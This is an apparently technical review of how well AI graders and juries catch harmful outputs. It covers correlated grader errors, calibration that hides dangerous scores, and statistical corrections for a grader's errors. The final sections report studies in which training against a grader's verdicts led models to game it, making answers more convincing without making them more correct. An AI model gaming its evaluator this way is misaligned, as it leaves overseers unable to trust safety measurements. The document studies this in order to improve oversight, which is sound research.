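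Averaging also hid some warnings. Two of the mean score's four errors were the diagnoses that all three graders missed, but only two graders missed each of the other two. The panel must have given those two a 1, its most serious score, because the average can be three points above a 2 only if every grader gives a 5. Both diagnoses could have killed or permanently injured a patient. For the average to reach 4, the more cautious grader must have given a 2 or 3 while the others gave two 5s or a 5 and a 4.

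Keeman and Keeman found the same problem with newer models. Their three graders differed greatly in how often they saw a serious failure:

| Type of failure | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling of a crisis | 26.7% | 30.8% | 9.7% |
| Boundaries with the user | 28.6% | 19.5% | 5.4% |
| Safety of advice | 4.1% | 15.3% | 1.5% |

In one conversation, a user had the means of self-harm at hand. The chatbot was warm but did not direct the user to a crisis service or involve a parent who was present. Gemini gave the reply 5 out of 5 for crisis handling, while Claude identified the safety failure in its written explanation. The jury's three scores averaged above 3, and the study counted only scores below 2.5 as failures, so the reply passed.

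Averaging works well when graders make random errors in both directions, but if one grader seldom notices danger, its high scores pull up the average for the outputs that should score lowest. Keeman and Keeman recommend setting the graders' weights separately for each type of harm by comparing them with experts. They had very little data for this themselves, because the psychologist had scored crisis handling in only about 11 messages. A simpler precaution is to keep each grader's score and look at the lowest one as well as the average.

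### Shared errors

A jury can catch what one member misses only if its members miss different things. If the Johannesburg graders had made their errors independently, the expected number of diagnoses missed by all three would have been:

95 × (5 ÷ 95) × (7 ÷ 95) × (3 ÷ 95) = 0.012

The actual number was two. If the graders' errors had been independent, a majority would also have missed about 0.7 diagnoses on average, but a majority missed five. The researchers chose graders from three different companies for diversity, but this did not prevent the overlap in errors.

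*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the problem on a larger scale. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people on each of 1,000 items. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent graders.

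Kohli expresses the overlap as an effective number of votes:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here *k* is the number of graders and φ is the average correlation between their errors. For the nine models, φ was 0.391, so they were worth 2.18 independent votes. Five of them would have been worth 1.96, and no number of graders with the same correlation could be worth more than 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

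The same formula gives about 1.4 effective votes for the three Johannesburg graders. The published counts fit a few different patterns of overlap, all with an average correlation of about 0.6. This estimate rests on only 15 errors, and some of the overlap may come from mistakes in the reference labels. When a panel wrongly labels a safe diagnosis harmful, good graders will all pass it and be counted as missing harm. Diagnoses missed by every grader are therefore worth checking for expert mistakes as well as for weaknesses the graders share.

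Kohli's task did not involve harm, and some of its items were ambiguous. Ambiguity was not the main cause, though, because the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of the people agreed. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more alike. Mixing models from different companies helped little, since the two models in each of the three most similar pairs came from different companies. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes also helped little, and the most accurate single model did about as well as, or better than, the full jury on every dataset.

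*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* extends this to newer models and a different type of grader. It tests Jev, the model used as a filter in the study above, which returns probabilities without writing out any reasoning. Despite this difference in design, three recent AI graders repeated most of Jev's most confident mistakes on scales with several levels. They gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. The pattern also appeared on HealthBench, the set of physician-reviewed health conversations. Juries that used the median verdict were never clearly more accurate than their best member.

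The correlation determines how much extra graders can help. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) models a jury's accuracy with a beta-binomial distribution, and the same model works for misses. Each harmful output has its own probability of being missed, drawn from a beta distribution. If *m* is the average miss rate, ρ the correlation and s = 1 ÷ ρ − 1, the distribution is Beta(ms, (1 − m)s). The probability that all *k* graders miss an output is then:

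P(all miss) = product over i = 0, …, k − 1 of (ms + i) ÷ (s + i)

The table uses the Johannesburg graders' average miss rate of 5.3% and a correlation of 0.6.

| Number of graders | Jury's miss rate, majority vote | Jury's miss rate, harmful if any grader says so |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| 9 | 4.6% | 1.2% |

For 95 harmful diagnoses and three graders, the model predicts 4.6 misses by majority vote and 2.4 by the stricter rule, close to the actual five and two. This is only a partial check, because the correlation came from the same data. Because the graders make such similar errors, adding six more to a majority vote barely reduces the misses. Adding them under the stricter rule halves the misses, but each new grader also adds false alarms.

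### Requiring every grader to agree

Two studies of code show the drawbacks of stricter voting rules. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) had juries of one to six models review AI-written database queries, and accepted a query only if every member called it correct. The equivalent rule for harm would treat an output as harmful if any grader called it harmful. The researchers could check the verdicts objectively by running each query on ten test databases.

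Some single models accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best juries of two or three models accepted somewhat fewer wrong queries and still passed almost all the correct ones. Juries of four or five accepted few wrong queries but rejected many more correct ones. The choice of members mattered at every size. Juries with the two strongest models tended to do best, and adding a weak model often made the jury worse. Results also varied with the model that wrote the queries, so a developer should test a jury on outputs from the model it will grade.

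A less extreme option is to let a minority reject an output. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models check AI-written feedback on students' programs. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, and a majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four votes were enough to reject an item, the models caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

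That jury still missed 69% of the invalid items because most of its members rarely rejected anything. On its own, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5%, but it also wrongly rejected 16% of the valid feedback, more than any other model. Jain and colleagues chose the four-vote rule because it gave the most accurate estimate of how much feedback was valid overall. A developer who wanted to minimise misses would probably require fewer votes and need expert labels to decide how many.

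About 10% of the verdicts in this study were unusable, often because a model had not followed the required format. A voting rule has to cover these cases. If unusable verdicts count as approval, a dangerous output can pass because a grader failed to answer properly. For severe harm, it is safer to run the grader again and flag the output if the verdict is still unusable.

### Adjusting scores to match the experts

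Score calibration adjusts a grader's scores after grading so that they match expert scores on average. Rouillard and colleagues use isotonic regression, which finds the best adjustment that never reverses the order of two scores. For each grader score, the method averages the experts' scores for the outputs that received it. If a grader score has a lower expert average than the score below it, the method merges the two groups and gives both their combined average. It repeats this until the averages never decrease as the grader score rises.

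Here is an example with 180 outputs:

| Grader's score | Outputs | Experts' average score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 40 | 3.30 | 3.20 |
| 3 | 40 | 3.10 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 60 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 5 | 20 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

The experts' average is higher for outputs the grader scored 2 than for those it scored 3, so the method merges the two averages. The calibrated scores then have the same mean as the experts' scores, 3.52. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends isotonic regression partly because it makes these means equal.

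But the lowest calibrated score is 2.65, because the 20 outputs that the grader scored 1 received a mix of expert scores. Suppose the experts gave six of them a 1, four a 2, four a 3, three a 4 and three a 5. The average is 2.65, even though half the outputs were harmful. That average is correct, but a developer counting calibrated scores below 2.5 would find no harmful outputs. The weaker the relationship between the grader's scores and the experts', the more the calibrated scores cluster around the middle.

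Calibration preserves the ranking information, so a cut-off of 3 on the calibrated scale flags the same 20 outputs as a cut-off of 2 on the original scale. It becomes dangerous when someone keeps the old cut-off or picks a new one without checking which outputs it flags.

For the same reason, calibration can't make one grader better at telling harmful outputs from safe ones. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) tested 17 calibration methods. Fourteen significantly reduced the difference between AI and human scores, but the median rank correlation with human scores stayed at 0.494. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), calibrating a grader with isotonic regression raised its agreement with the reference on which option was better from 66.3% to only 66.5%.

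Adding other information, such as answer length, lets a method change the ranking, but the results are mixed. *Causal Judge Evaluation* reports that including length improved the ranking, because graders often favour longer answers regardless of quality. In the other study, adding variables lowered agreement to 58.8%, because the method had learned patterns that did not hold for new data.

### The dangerous tail in the Johannesburg scores

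Rouillard and colleagues fitted a separate isotonic regression for each of the three graders and each of the four scales. This calibration removed the jury's average shift of 0.93 points on patient safety and reduced its RMSE from 1.70 to 1.33. The companion paper, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, used both raw and calibrated scores to count dangerous diagnoses by ten AI models and by the ward.

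| Source of the diagnoses | Raw score below 2 | Calibrated score below 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten AI models | 352 of 2,734 (12.9%) | 28 of 2,734 (1.0%) |
| Ward | 65 of 300 (21.7%) | 5 of 300 (1.7%) |

For individual AI models, the share ranged from 10% to 18% on the raw scores but was at most 2% on the calibrated scores, even though the diagnoses were the same. Someone who saw only the calibrated scores might conclude that dangerous diagnoses were very rare, but the primary panels had given 29% of the diagnoses in the calibration sample a safety score of 1 or 2. That sample included some weaker models, but they are unlikely to account for most of the difference.

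Part of the drop comes from the changed threshold. According to the paper, calibrated scores are about one point higher, so 2.5 is a stricter standard, comparable to about 1.5 on the raw scale. The published averages suggest that it is stricter still. On the overall score, which combines diagnostic accuracy, patient safety and the list of alternative diagnoses, calibration raised the best model from 3.35 to 4.01 and the ward from 2.50 to 3.57. This cut the gap between them by about half, and the other models' averages fall almost exactly on a straight line between these two points. Extending the line puts a raw score of 2 at about 3.3 after calibration, and even a raw score of 1, the lowest possible, at about 2.8. The true curve can't be perfectly straight, since a few diagnoses did fall below 2.5, but the line explains why so few did.

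The paper is also inconsistent about which score it counted. The text applies the thresholds to the patient safety score, but the table caption applies them to the overall score. The difference matters because good accuracy can make up for poor safety in the overall score. A diagnosis with 1 for safety, 4 for accuracy and 3 for its list of alternatives would score 2.6 overall and so not be counted under the raw threshold of 2, even though the graders considered critical harm likely.

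The severe error rate of 4.2% applies only to the uncalibrated jury, and Rouillard and colleagues do not report a rate after calibration. They say that the calibrated jury matches or outperforms the re-score panels "across all metrics", but those metrics are average shift, RMSE, rank correlation and kappa. Calibration raises low scores the most, so it could create new severe errors among diagnoses with a panel score of 1.

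Predicting the probability of harm is a better way to calibrate for danger than predicting the average score. The method is the same, but each expert label is now 1 for harmful and 0 for safe. In the 180-output example, a grader score of 1 would become a 50% probability of harm, which is a clearer warning than a middling safety score. A developer could flag every output above a chosen probability, such as 5%, and measure the severe error rate at that cut-off on outputs not used for calibration. Calibrated averages would still be useful for comparing the overall quality of different models.

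## Correcting a reported harm rate for the grader's errors

To estimate how often a model produces harmful outputs, developers often run a grader on thousands of outputs and report the share it flags. Misses lower that share and false alarms raise it. In the Microsoft test described earlier, people rated 2.9% of the decisions harmful, while GPT-5 flagged 6.1% and DeepSeek V3.1 flagged 2.4%. GPT-5's rate was about twice the rate from human ratings because its false alarms far outnumbered its misses. DeepSeek's rate was close to the human one because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out.

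A simple formula can correct the total if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are known. It doesn't identify the outputs that the grader missed.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The grader flags some harmful outputs correctly and some safe ones by mistake:

flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flagged share = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

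Solving for the true rate gives the correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening tests:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader flags 10% of outputs and has a specificity of 95%, which means a false alarm rate of 5%. Subtracting the false alarm rate from the flagged rate leaves 5%. Dividing that by the sensitivity minus the false alarm rate gives a corrected harm rate of 6.7% if the sensitivity is 80% (0.05 / 0.75) and 9.1% if it is 60% (0.05 / 0.55).

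The denominator is Youden's J, the rate at which the grader flags harmful outputs minus the rate at which it flags safe ones. This is the same difference used earlier to compare published studies. If J is zero, the correction has no solution.

These formulas treat "harmful" as the positive class, but several papers treat "correct" as positive. Lee and colleagues do this, so their sensitivity is the specificity used here, and their specificity is the sensitivity. Their version gives the same answer if the share of outputs entered is also the share the grader judged correct. Mixing the two conventions can produce impossible results. In the first example, swapping the 80% sensitivity and the 95% specificity while keeping the flagged share at 10% gives a harm rate of −13%.

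The correction also depends on whose judgement is treated as correct. In *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), an AI model labelled 23.3% of a set of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency as educational. The corrected figure was 19.5% using the study's agreed labels as the standard, 12.7% using one annotator's labels and 24.0% using the other's.

### Why false alarms dominate when harm is rare

The table shows what a grader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% would report at different true rates.

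| True harm rate | Flagged share | Share of flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 5.8% | 86% |
| 5% | 8.8% | 54% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 20% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 6% |

At a true harm rate of 20%, the grader's misses and false alarms cancel. The grader overstates the harm rate when the true rate is lower than that and understates it when the true rate is higher. If a developer cut the true rate from 5% to 1%, the flagged share would fall only from 8.8% to 5.8%.

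When harm is rare, a small error in the estimated specificity therefore changes the corrected rate a lot. If the grader flags 6% of outputs and has a sensitivity of 80%, the corrected rate is zero at a specificity of 94%, 1.3% at 95% and 2.6% at 96%. Errors in sensitivity have less effect. At a specificity of 95%, lowering the sensitivity from 80% to 60% only raises the corrected rate from 1.3% to 1.8%.

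At a specificity of 93%, the corrected rate would be −1.4%. For any grader better than chance, a negative result means the flagged share is lower than the estimated false alarm rate. The estimate may be off by chance, or the grader may raise fewer false alarms on these outputs than on the ones the experts labelled. A negative result isn't evidence that the model is harmless.

Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, measured how often four AI models recommend films missing from a catalogue. An AI grader put the rates between 0.6% and 2.7%, but correcting for the grader's errors made three of the four negative. Ravikumar attributes this to the small number of labels, since only three of the hand-checked titles were missing from the catalogue. But the published figures imply that the grader caught all three and wrongly flagged one of the 40 titles that were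 in the catalogue. That is a false alarm rate of 2.5%, which is higher than the share of recommendations the grader flagged for three of the four models.

A common response is to replace negative results with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does when estimating how often reviewers make similar comments. This is reasonable for a point estimate, but the upper end of the interval is more informative.

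If a grader flags nothing, the correction gives zero or less and can't recover the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand. The chatbot's automated check flagged none of 100 test conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. The check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so its verdicts contained almost no information about quality. Zhang and colleagues also consider a check that has a sensitivity of about 20% and flags 10% of conversations. The true defect rate would be 50% if the check never raised false alarms and 33% if its specificity were 95%.

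### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The flagged share, the sensitivity and the specificity all come from samples, so all three add uncertainty. Let *F* be the flagged share among *N* graded outputs and *T* the corrected rate. The experts have labelled *H* harmful and *S* safe outputs to estimate the sensitivity *Se* and the specificity *Sp*. The standard error is then approximately:

√[F(1 − F) ÷ N + T² × Se(1 − Se) ÷ H + (1 − T)² × Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ S] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

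If the corrected rate of 6.7% in the example comes from 10,000 graded outputs, 100 harmful labels and 100 safe labels, its standard error is 2.8 percentage points and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 12%. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for 96% of the variance, so grading another million outputs would barely narrow the interval. Lee and colleagues add small-sample adjustments to this formula, which move the interval to between 0% and 11%.

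Simulation is an alternative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resamples its data 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sensitivity and specificity and recalculating the corrected rate. Crayton draws these values from beta distributions like those used earlier for miss rates.

The interval also depends on how the expert labels are divided between harmful and safe outputs. Lee and colleagues first collect a small pilot sample, such as ten labels of each kind, to get rough error rates. They then divide the remaining labels so that, with "harmful" as the positive class:

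S ÷ H ≈ (1 − F) ÷ F × √[(1 − Sp) ÷ (1 − Se)]

In the example, the ratio is 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, so 200 labels should cover about 164 safe outputs and 36 harmful ones. This reduces the margin of error from 5.4 to 4.4 points. But measuring the severe error rate requires as many harmful outputs as possible, so a team that wants both that rate and the corrected harm rate from the same labels has to compromise.

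The grader may be unnecessary. If experts labelled 200 randomly chosen outputs and 6.7% were harmful, the margin of error would be only 3.5 percentage points. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected grader beats expert labels alone, assuming it can grade unlimited outputs. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% when half the outputs are harmful, and about 95% when 6.7% are. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

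### More precise alternatives

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the Rogan–Gladen correction with a family of methods called prediction-powered inference (PPI). PPI measures the grader's net error on a random sample of outputs that experts have labelled, then subtracts that error from the share of outputs the grader flagged. It doesn't need the grader's sensitivity or specificity.

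Suppose a grader flags 10% of a large set of outputs, and experts label 200 of them at random:

| | Grader: harmful | Grader: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts: harmful** | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| **Experts: safe** | 10 | 176 | 186 |
| **Total** | 22 | 178 | 200 |

In the sample, the grader flagged 11% of outputs and the experts flagged 7%, so the grader's rate was four percentage points too high. PPI subtracts this difference from the reported rate of 10%, which gives 6%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 5.8%.

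A refinement called PPI++ starts from the experts' figure and uses the grader only to adjust it:

estimate = experts' rate + λ × (flagged share in the full set − flagged share in the sample)

The weight λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible, and it shrinks towards zero for a useless grader. Here it is about 0.5, so the estimate is 7% + 0.5 × (10% − 11%) = 6.5%.

Chen and colleagues show that for yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ is equivalent in large samples to a more intuitive method based on efficient influence functions. In the table, 12 of the 22 flagged outputs and 2 of the 178 passed outputs are harmful. The grader flags 10% of the full set and passes 90%, so the estimated harm rate is 10% × 12/22 + 90% × 2/178, which is also 6.5%. A team that has sampled flagged and passed outputs separately can do the same calculation.

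The next table applies their variance formulas to 10,000 graded outputs and 200 random expert labels, assuming a true harm rate of 6.7% and a grader with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±4.4 points |
| Expert labels alone | ±3.5 points |
| PPI | ±3.4 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.7 points |

Chen and colleagues prove that PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples unless the grader is perfect. The advantage is greatest with weak graders. In simulations where sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. On Chatbot Arena data with 40 to 50 human labels, the 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen, which makes the Rogan–Gladen intervals nearly useless.

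These results assume that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the ones being evaluated. If half of the labelled outputs were harmful because the team had searched for harm, the grader in the example would flag 42.5% of the labelled outputs and the experts 50%. PPI would add the difference of 7.5 percentage points to the flagged share, giving an estimate of 17.5% instead of 6.7%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 6.7%, provided the grader's sensitivity and specificity were the same on the labelled outputs as on the ones being evaluated. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

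Two other methods build on sensitivity and specificity. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* estimates them jointly with the harm rate and restricts sensitivity and specificity to 75% credible intervals from the expert labels. This restriction introduces some bias but prevents implausible values when labels are scarce. The method's mean squared error was up to 9% lower than that of comparable methods, and up to 30% lower when the researchers made separate estimates for groups of outputs with similar grader confidence.

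*Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the limit instead of the estimate, which suits a developer who only needs to know whether the harm rate is below that limit. With the grader in the example, a 5% limit on harm becomes a limit of 5% + 0.75 × 5% = 8.75% on the share of outputs flagged. The test still has to allow for uncertainty about the grader's error rates.

### When the labels come from another model

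Reusing one set of expert labels for every new model would save a lot of money. The Rogan–Gladen correction allows this if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for each model's outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that when they differ, the correction can make a comparison between models worse than one based on the raw flagged shares.

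Suppose a new model makes subtler mistakes than the old one, and also writes safe answers that trigger fewer false alarms:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Grader's sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Grader's specificity | 95% | 97% |
| Flagged share | 9.5% | 7.6% |
| Corrected with the old model's labels | 6.0% | 3.4% |
| Corrected with each model's own labels | 6.0% | 8.0% |

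The new model is a third more harmful than the old one, but correcting it with the old model's labels makes it look little more than half as harmful. Fiedler derives a formula for the error:

error = [true rate × change in sensitivity − (1 − true rate) × change in specificity] ÷ J

The true rate is that of the new model, the changes in sensitivity and specificity are from the old model to the new, and J is the grader's value on the old model's outputs. In the example, the error is −4.6 points. The two-point rise in specificity contributes slightly more to this error than the 20-point fall in sensitivity, because most outputs are safe.

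Dividing by J makes the problem worse for weak graders. With shared labels, the corrected difference between two models is the difference between their flagged shares, divided by J. With a J of 0.75, a misleading gap of one point becomes 1.3 points. With GPT-4o-mini, which had a J of about 0.28 on the adversarial counselling dialogues described earlier, the same gap would become 3.6 points.

Fiedler found such failures on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Two AI graders judged the reasoning of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, without seeing their final answers. In biology, Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. One grader, Mistral Large, had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. These are its results:

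| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own labels | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made an already wrong result much worse, and the error was not apparent from its interval. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections removed the false confidence, but their interval was too wide to use. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, and the interval narrowly excluded the true value.

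Checking whether J differs between models would have revealed the problem in biology, but finding no clear difference doesn't guarantee that a shared correction is accurate. In mathematics, the same grader had a J of 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. The models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded zero.

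Changing the prompt can cause the same problem. The false alarm rate of Crayton's grader ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six types of prompt, although these estimates were imprecise. For two of the prompts, the raw difference in unsupported claims was 11.3 points, compared with 7.0 points using the reference labels. Correcting each prompt separately gave a difference of 3.2 points, with a wide interval (−15 to +20) because each correction used only 48 labelled responses.

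### What to do instead

The safest approach is to have experts label a random sample of each model's outputs and use PPI++ or the equivalent calculation. To compare two models, experts should label both models' answers to the same prompts. Fiedler found that PPI++ with separate labels was the most reliable method tested, but recommends making weaker claims whenever J is low.

A developer who has only the old model's labels can still report a range. In the example, the new model's flagged share was 7.6%. If the grader's sensitivity on the new model could be anywhere from 60% to 80% and its specificity from 95% to 97%, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.4% to 8.0%. That range includes the old model's 6.0%, so the developer can't tell which model is safer. A good next step would be to collect a small sample of the new model's safe outputs, which would help narrow the range for specificity.

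Published results should include the raw share of outputs the grader flagged, the counts used to calculate sensitivity and specificity, and the source of the labelled outputs. The Johannesburg papers report neither sensitivity nor specificity at the cut-off used for the jury's uncalibrated figure of 12.9% dangerous diagnoses, so readers can't correct that figure from the papers.

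## Deciding what a grader may be used for

A grader can be accurate enough for one job and not for another. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, tested one at the Mayo Clinic on 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients and a chatbot that answered questions about their procedures. Physicians judged 72.2% of the chatbot's responses correct and the grader judged 71.1% correct, which is close enough for tracking overall quality. But the grader passed 35 of the 357 responses that the physicians judged incorrect, or 9.8%. The totals nearly matched only because it also flagged 50 correct responses, and those false alarms did nothing for the patients who received the other 35. (Some of the incorrect responses were merely incomplete, so 9.8% is not quite a severe error rate.)

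### What a miss costs in each use

| Use | What a miss does | What the developer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | Favours models whose harms the grader overlooks | Whether the miss rate differs between models |
| Approving a release | Makes a model look safer than it is | The miss rate on that model's outputs |
| Screening live outputs | Lets a harmful output reach a user | How many misses to expect |
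| Supplying the training signal | Rewards the model for a harmful output | How the miss rate changes during training |

Grader errors do the least damage when the grader is used only to rank models, because they matter only if they change the order. If a grader misses 20% of every model's harmful outputs and raises false alarms equally often for each, the safest model still comes first. In Johannesburg, Rouillard and colleagues compared the jury's ranking of eight sources of diagnoses with the primary panels' ranking. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.78, so the rankings agreed on roughly nine pairs in ten. Both rankings were based on overall quality, though, and a jury that ranks quality well could still be poor at ranking models by how often they cause harm.

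Rankings are less reliable when the grader favours one kind of author. Pakull and colleagues had graders choose between human-written and AI-written hospital discharge summaries. Experts preferred the human-written summary in 84.6% of comparisons, and one of the better graders preferred it in 66.3%. That grader's choice differed from the experts' in 41.7% of comparisons (95% confidence interval, 27% to 58%).

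Picking the model with the best score also tends to overstate how good that model is. Suppose a grader flags 5% of the outputs of each of ten equally safe models in the long run. With 1,000 outputs per model, the lowest of the ten observed rates will be about 3.9% on average, just by chance. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates this effect for systems that keep a change only if it raises the measured score. If changes really make the system one point worse and the measurement error has a standard deviation of one point, the changes that are kept will appear to improve the system by about half a point on average. Testing the winner again on fresh outputs removes this bias.

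When a grader informs a release decision, the harmful outputs it misses lower the reported harm rate, and a wrong approval exposes every user. But the developer has time to have experts label a sample and correct the rate for the grader's errors, although the correction can't reveal a kind of harm that is absent from the sample. In screening, there is no time to check most outputs again, and in training, each miss rewards the model for a harmful output.

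### How many harmful outputs get past a screen

Suppose a chatbot produces 100,000 outputs, of which 2%, or 2,000, are harmful. The number of harmful outputs the grader passes is 2,000 multiplied by the severe error rate. For the table, suppose also that the grader wrongly flags 5% of the 98,000 safe outputs and passes the other 93,100.

| Severe error rate | Harmful outputs passed | Share of passed outputs that are harmful |
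|---|---|---|
| 4.2% (the Johannesburg jury) | 84 | 0.09% |
| 10% (the best grader of oncology letters) | 200 | 0.21% |
| 22.6% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 on suicide-risk conversations) | about 453 | 0.48% |
| 100% (no screening) | 2,000 | 2% |

The jury's 84 is probably too low, because its 4.2% counts only disagreements of at least three points.

The last column comes from this formula, where *p* is the prevalence of harm, *m* the severe error rate and *s* the specificity:

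share of passed outputs that are harmful = p × m ÷ [p × m + (1 − p) × s]

In the third row, a developer could truthfully advertise that 99.5% of the outputs that pass the screen are safe, even though 98% would be safe without it and about 453 people would still receive harmful advice. The harmful share of passed outputs is small mainly because *p* is small. With the same grader, that share would be 0.02% if 0.1% of all outputs were harmful, and 5.6% if 20% were.

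The share can make the worse grader look better. When 20% of outputs are harmful, the share is 1.1% for a grader that misses 4.2% of them. That is more than twice the share for the grader that misses 22.6% when 2% of outputs are harmful. The share is useful for estimating the risk to users of a particular system, but developers should compare graders by their severe error rates.

The screen also creates review work. In the first row, it flags 1,916 harmful outputs and 4,900 safe ones. Checking them all would take more than 800 hours at the 7.3 minutes per item that clinicians needed for the hospital summaries described earlier. Automatically blocking or rewriting every flagged output would take less time, but 4,900 people whose answers were safe would get a worse answer or none.

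### Why training makes the measured rate out of date

A severe error rate describes one grader on one set of harmful outputs, and training against the grader changes that set. Suppose a model produces 95 blatantly harmful outputs and 5 subtly harmful ones, and the grader misses 1% of the blatant ones and half of the subtle ones. Its severe error rate is about 3.5%. Training then penalises the outputs the grader catches, and the blatant ones fall to 10 while the subtle ones stay at 5. The model is much safer and the grader is unchanged, but the grader's severe error rate is now about 17%, because it misses about 2.6 of the 15 remaining harmful outputs. If training also doubles the number of subtle ones, because half of them earn high grades, the rate rises to about 26%.

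Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured such a change. Small Qwen3 models answered school mathematics problems and graded their own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training then rewarded the answers they accepted. Zhou kept a frozen copy of the original grader and tested it on wrong answers from before and after training. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the frozen grader accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after.

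Zhou also checked every answer against a solution that neither the model nor the grader was given. Accuracy stayed at about 20%, while the share of answers the grader accepted rose from 72% to 94%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, accuracy rose slightly and the gap between acceptance and accuracy did not grow. Training on the grader's verdicts therefore very likely caused the wider gap.

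A jury of three models from different companies offered only limited protection. It accepted an answer only if all three agreed, but it still passed 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% after.

These rates are extreme partly because Zhou stopped the models from reasoning at length, which kept accuracy low. The gap between the share of answers accepted and the true accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so it must be small when a model is nearly always right. In a test that allowed reasoning, accuracy was 84% and the gap after training was about nine points, but the grader still accepted 54% of the remaining wrong answers. A developer whose model rarely causes harm might therefore see almost no change in overall figures while the grader misses most of the remaining harm.

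The best evidence from medicine is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model on medical questions, using a grader that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 training steps, they had three stronger AI models check the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

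Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the three models on 83% of criteria, which gave little indication of how training would go. A better grader clearly helped, but problems remained. Judges using the criteria preferred the model trained with gpt-oss-120b on 86% of questions, but without the criteria the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78%. About 90% of the weight in the criteria went to things an answer should contain, and the trained model wrote longer answers with more false claims. The reference is a panel of AI models, so the study can't rule out errors that the panel and the graders share. It also measured unmet criteria in general, not only harm.

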